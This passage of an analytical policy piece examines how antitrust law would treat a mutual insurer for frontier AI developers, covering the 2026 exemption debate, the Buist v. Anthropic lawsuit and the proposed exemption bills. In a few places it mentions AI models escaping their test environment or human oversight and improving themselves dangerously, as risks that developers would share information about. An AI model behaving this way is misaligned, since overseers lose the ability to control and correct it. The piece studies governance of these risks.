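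An important weakness in the comparison with AI is that the board of an AI mutual might include most of the companies that compete to sell frontier models. In the shipping case, the Commission was concerned with competition between clubs to sell insurance. Thousands of shipowners still competed for cargo, and no club's board could control that competition.

The case also shows that antitrust law can reduce the money available to victims. A shipowner facing a $10 billion claim would have had full cover under the old minimum but would have been $5.75 billion short under the new one. The Commission had reason to think a call for $18 billion could bankrupt many shipowners. Most shipowners' organisations did not object to the lower limit, but the potential victims of an oil spill did not choose the policy.

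### How European law treats pools now

A European AI pool could no longer seek the kind of exemption the clubs received. Since a 2004 reform, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *European Commission closes investigation* (2012). An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it brings economic benefits, gives customers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market.

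Under rules introduced in 2010, an insurance pool was automatically exempt if its members' market share was below a ceiling of 20% or 25%. The shipowners' clubs far exceeded that ceiling, according to Insurance Times' *A finding that P&I clubs flouted anti-trust provisions*. A pool for a new kind of risk was exempt for its first three years, whatever its size. Catastrophes caused by AI might have counted as a new kind of risk, but the Commission let these rules expire in 2017.

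A mutual of all the frontier developers could probably show that its members needed one another to obtain the cover. If it also influenced when they released models, it would have more trouble showing that it left enough competition in the market. European law would be stricter than American law about unexplained refusals. The European Commission considered that the clubs abused their dominant position by having no objective conditions for reinsuring commercial insurers and no right of appeal.

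### When the law requires developers to have cover

A legal duty to carry insurance would give the mutual far more power over competitors. Under Trout's mandate, a developer that the mutual rejected could buy perhaps $500 million of the required $2 billion in cover from commercial insurers, so it could not legally do the work covered by the mandate. By contrast, a law firm that ALAS rejects can buy a policy elsewhere and keep its clients.

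The members would have a strong motive to misuse this power. Suppose that each year a start-up would pay $50 million in premiums but take $1 billion in profit from the existing members. The members would be better off excluding it, even if it were perfectly safe. They could also admit it but charge it too much. A start-up with $500 million in revenue could hardly afford a $200 million premium, though Alphabet easily could. Trout's suggestion that the required cover rise with a developer's activity would help.

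Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northwest* decision, a court might be able to condemn such a mutual's refusals outright, because the mutual would control something that every competitor needed. The mandate would not be a defence, since requiring developers to have insurance would not require the mutual to reject anyone.

Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring the mutual to accept any developer that met published safety standards and giving rejected developers a quick appeal to a regulator. The regulator would also need to review premiums, because the mutual could otherwise exclude a developer by charging more than it could afford. But members would have less freedom to reject a company they distrusted, even though they understood its technology better than the regulator did.

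Lawmakers could also provide a second source of cover by creating Trout's joint underwriting association alongside the mutual, rather than as a fallback, and letting rejected developers apply to it. The insurers in the association would lose nothing if a start-up took customers from the existing developers, so they would have no commercial reason to keep it out of the market. They might still charge it more than the mutual would, but a start-up with good safeguards would have an alternative to the mutual.

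## Should AI developers get an antitrust exemption for safety work?

A mutual that delayed dangerous models would face a much lower risk of lawsuits if Congress exempted it from antitrust law. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers started a public argument about an exemption. They were concerned with safety talks and slower development rather than insurance, but a mutual would need some of the same permissions and would probably face the same opponents.

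### What the developers asked for

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least make them possible. Officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals the same day.

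OpenAI did not think the companies needed a waiver, and Altman wrote that they could begin without one or any new legislation. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He cited airlines as an industry in which competitors help one another with safety.

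Amodei's waiver would let a mutual's members discuss one another's near-misses more freely. It might not cover a contract that cancels a member's insurance for releasing a model that failed a test. If OpenAI is right, developers could start the incident reviews now and seek legal protection only for the riskier parts of a mutual.

It is unclear how much antitrust law is holding developers back. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites this testimony and reports that company lawyers' fears are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Its writers had drafted their own exemption proposal, so they are not neutral. OpenAI's weeks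 of talks show that the law does not prevent all cooperation, though talks are easier to defend in court than the binding rules a mutual would need.

### Why officials were suspicious

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors, and that an exemption made the request more worrying. He did not name Anthropic and said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

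Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", business slang for building protection against competitors.

Ferguson's objection is strong against an exempt mutual combined with Trout's mandate, because an exemption that covered refusals would let established developers shut out a start-up without having to justify it in court. It is much weaker against a voluntary mutual that only reviews incidents, because a start-up could stay out and keep selling its models.

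President Trump objected that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas Ferguson thinks it would protect them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has taken part in Senate hearings on AI, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. So even a limited exemption for safety talks has influential opponents, and one for a compulsory insurer would probably have more.

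Some critics outside the government also distrust the developers but still want safety talks to happen. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but proposes a way to structure the talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. A mutual that followed this approach might begin with incident reviews under published rules and wait to take on any power to delay models until a government was willing to supervise it.

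### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed, mostly through the public statements of September 12, to slow their progress, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

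The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. They also do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could escape human control and kill everyone if powerful companies were left to manage its safety through private agreements.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, was still at the complaint stage on October 3, and the court had not certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs may struggle most to prove that there was an agreement, because each company can slow down on its own, and four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything.

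A mutual would make an agreement between competitors much easier to prove. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a pause works best if developers commit to it, check one another's compliance and punish anyone who breaks it. But these features are also the best evidence of such an agreement. A mutual would put them in a written contract, so its members would have to argue that the agreement was lawful, not that it didn't exist.

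The damages could be large. If a court decided that an illegal delay had made a subscription worth $1 less a month to 10 million people for a year, those subscribers would have lost $120 million. The companies would owe $360 million, because antitrust law triples private plaintiffs' damages.

### What developers could do under existing law

A third view, between Amodei's request and Ferguson's suspicion, is that developers can do a good deal without an exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One explained that new technology might soon make Congress's rules obsolete,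 whereas an agency could more easily amend or withdraw its guidance. Another preferred guidance to an exemption but doubted that today's agencies would handle it well.

This position suits an insurance pool better than a general slowdown, because sharing losses carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to delay models.

The table compares three existing kinds of protection with the exemption that two senators proposed in July. Where one of these does not cover an activity, ordinary antitrust law applies, so the activity may still be legal.

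| Activity of a mutual | Business review letter | Guidance like that on cyber threats | Joint research statute | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting near-misses | Could clear it | Would cover it | Only as part of joint research | Would cover it |
| Joint safety research | Could clear it | Might cover some of it | Covers it | Would cover it |
| Sharing losses and setting premiums | Could clear it | No | No | No |
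| Refusing or expelling a developer | Could clear fair rules | No | No | No |
| Delaying a member's model | Perhaps for short tests | No | No | Would cover it after notice |

To get a business review letter, a company describes its plans to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge them. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A mutual could submit its premium formula, admission rules and limits on who may see members' data. This is the only one of the four routes that could cover the whole mutual.

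Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for researchers who need to warn another company about an urgent danger. The delay would matter less to a mutual, since it would also need time to raise capital and obtain an insurance licence. Delays could become a problem later if the mutual needed a new letter each time it changed its rules. The letter also would not stop a state or a private company from suing.

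Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust work, said on September 17 that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting but that none had asked for one. He also said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cyber threat information (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*).

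The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidance on sharing cybersecurity information in 2014, after companies' lawyers warned them against sharing information about attacks with competitors. The agencies said antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing, and they distinguished technical details of a threat from information about prices, output and business plans. Similar guidance for AI could assure developers that they may report how a model escaped its test environment. It would not help a mutual collect the usage figures and release dates it needs to set premiums, because those are information about output and business plans.

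The agencies could include AI in broader guidance. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to address AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, recommended safe harbours for joint safety testing and work on standards.

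State attorneys general asked the agencies not to create fixed safe harbours for sharing information, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. They would rather examine each arrangement as a whole. Federal guidance does not bind them, so a mutual that followed it exactly could still face a lawsuit from a state.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection for a narrower range of work. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research that qualifies. If the participants notify the agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount. Just Security says the notification process seldom suits AI researchers, because it requires a formal contract and their work moves quickly. A mutual would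 have contracts anyway, so it could use the Act for a joint laboratory that developed better safety tests.

The Act does not protect agreements about when members may sell their products. It does cover organisations that set technical standards, though not their members, and only if the organisations follow open procedures with a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A mutual whose five owners wrote its safety rules in private would probably not qualify.

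### The exemption in the defence bill

Supporters of an exemption point out that the 2014 guidance on cyber threats did not reassure companies enough. Congress passed an exemption for sharing cyber threat information in December 2015, only 20 months later. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested using that law as a model for AI.

Representative Bob Latta took a similar approach in June 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the annual defence bill. On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Both texts predate Amodei's essay. The senators presented their bill mainly as a defence against Chinese theft of American AI, and Google and the Heritage Foundation supported it, according to the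 Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026).

Besides theft, the Senate bill covers AI that helps people build weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, escapes human oversight or dangerously improves itself. Developers could exchange information about these risks and lend one another staff, equipment and software. They could also agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. If the plaintiffs in *Buist* are right that the companies made an agreement on September 12, the bill would not have protected it unless the companies had sent such a notice beforehand.

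The most troublesome condition for a mutual is that the cooperation must have security as its "exclusive purpose", with only insubstantial exceptions. Suppose a mutual inspects developer E and reports that E's models could escape their test environment. The mutual uses the report to make E fix the flaw, which meets the condition, but also to raise E's premium. A court might decide that setting premiums was a substantial second purpose and that the exemption did not apply. Having a separate body inspect members, as nuclear operators do, might not solve this. The Senate bill protects a company that receives information only if the company uses it for security, and an insurer would use the inspectors' reports to set premiums.

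The section on sharing information also does not permit boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, so it would be little help to a mutual that expelled a member or compared members' costs to calculate premiums. The bill would not easily cover payments to victims after a catastrophe either, since it is about reducing risks rather than compensating people for harm. The mutual would have to defend these activities under ordinary antitrust law or the partial exemption for insurance.

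The exemption would also be only a defence, so the developers would have to show in court that they had probably acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. The Justice Department could still stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger. For example, holding back a model that finds software flaws might leave hospitals exposed to attacks that the model could have helped prevent.

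The House version would suit a mutual less well. It protects exchanges of information and assistance meant to coordinate a delay, whereas the Senate version expressly protects the agreement itself. The House version also removes the protection if the Justice Department or the FTC determines that companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. Members could lose their exemption if the FTC decided that their safety rules were a pretext for excluding competitors.

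Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so the exemption had a better chance as part of that bill than as a separate law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. A person familiar with the matter told Claims Journal that lawmakers had added the Schiff-Banks proposal to the bill. But Claims Journal considered any AI proposal unlikely to pass before the end of 2026, and neither version appears to have become law by early December.

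### Combining an exemption with a duty to pay

Friedman proposes a single law that would both grant the antitrust exemption and make developers liable for one another's catastrophes. The Senate bill would allow much the same cooperation on safety but, unlike Friedman's proposal, would give developers no new financial reason to cooperate.

However, that financial reason might not satisfy the Senate bill's test. A developer that pressed a competitor to improve its safeguards would be protecting the public but also trying to avoid paying billions of dollars, and a court could treat saving money as a second purpose. Friedman's exemption would therefore need to let developers protect their own money as well as the public. It would also need to specify whether they could force a competitor to stop work or only advise it, since sharing a safety tool threatens competition much less than delaying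 a rival's model.

Ferguson would probably be suspicious of this combination too, because it pairs an exemption with a new legal burden. A start-up might never enter the market if it had to help pay for the largest developers' disasters. Exempting small companies from the payments would reduce this problem.

Felstead prefers a law that would require developers to stop work when a model reached specified levels of dangerous capability. Developers would then need no antitrust exemption for the pause itself. A mutual could run the tests and report the results to the government, and its members would not have to decide when a competitor must stop. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.
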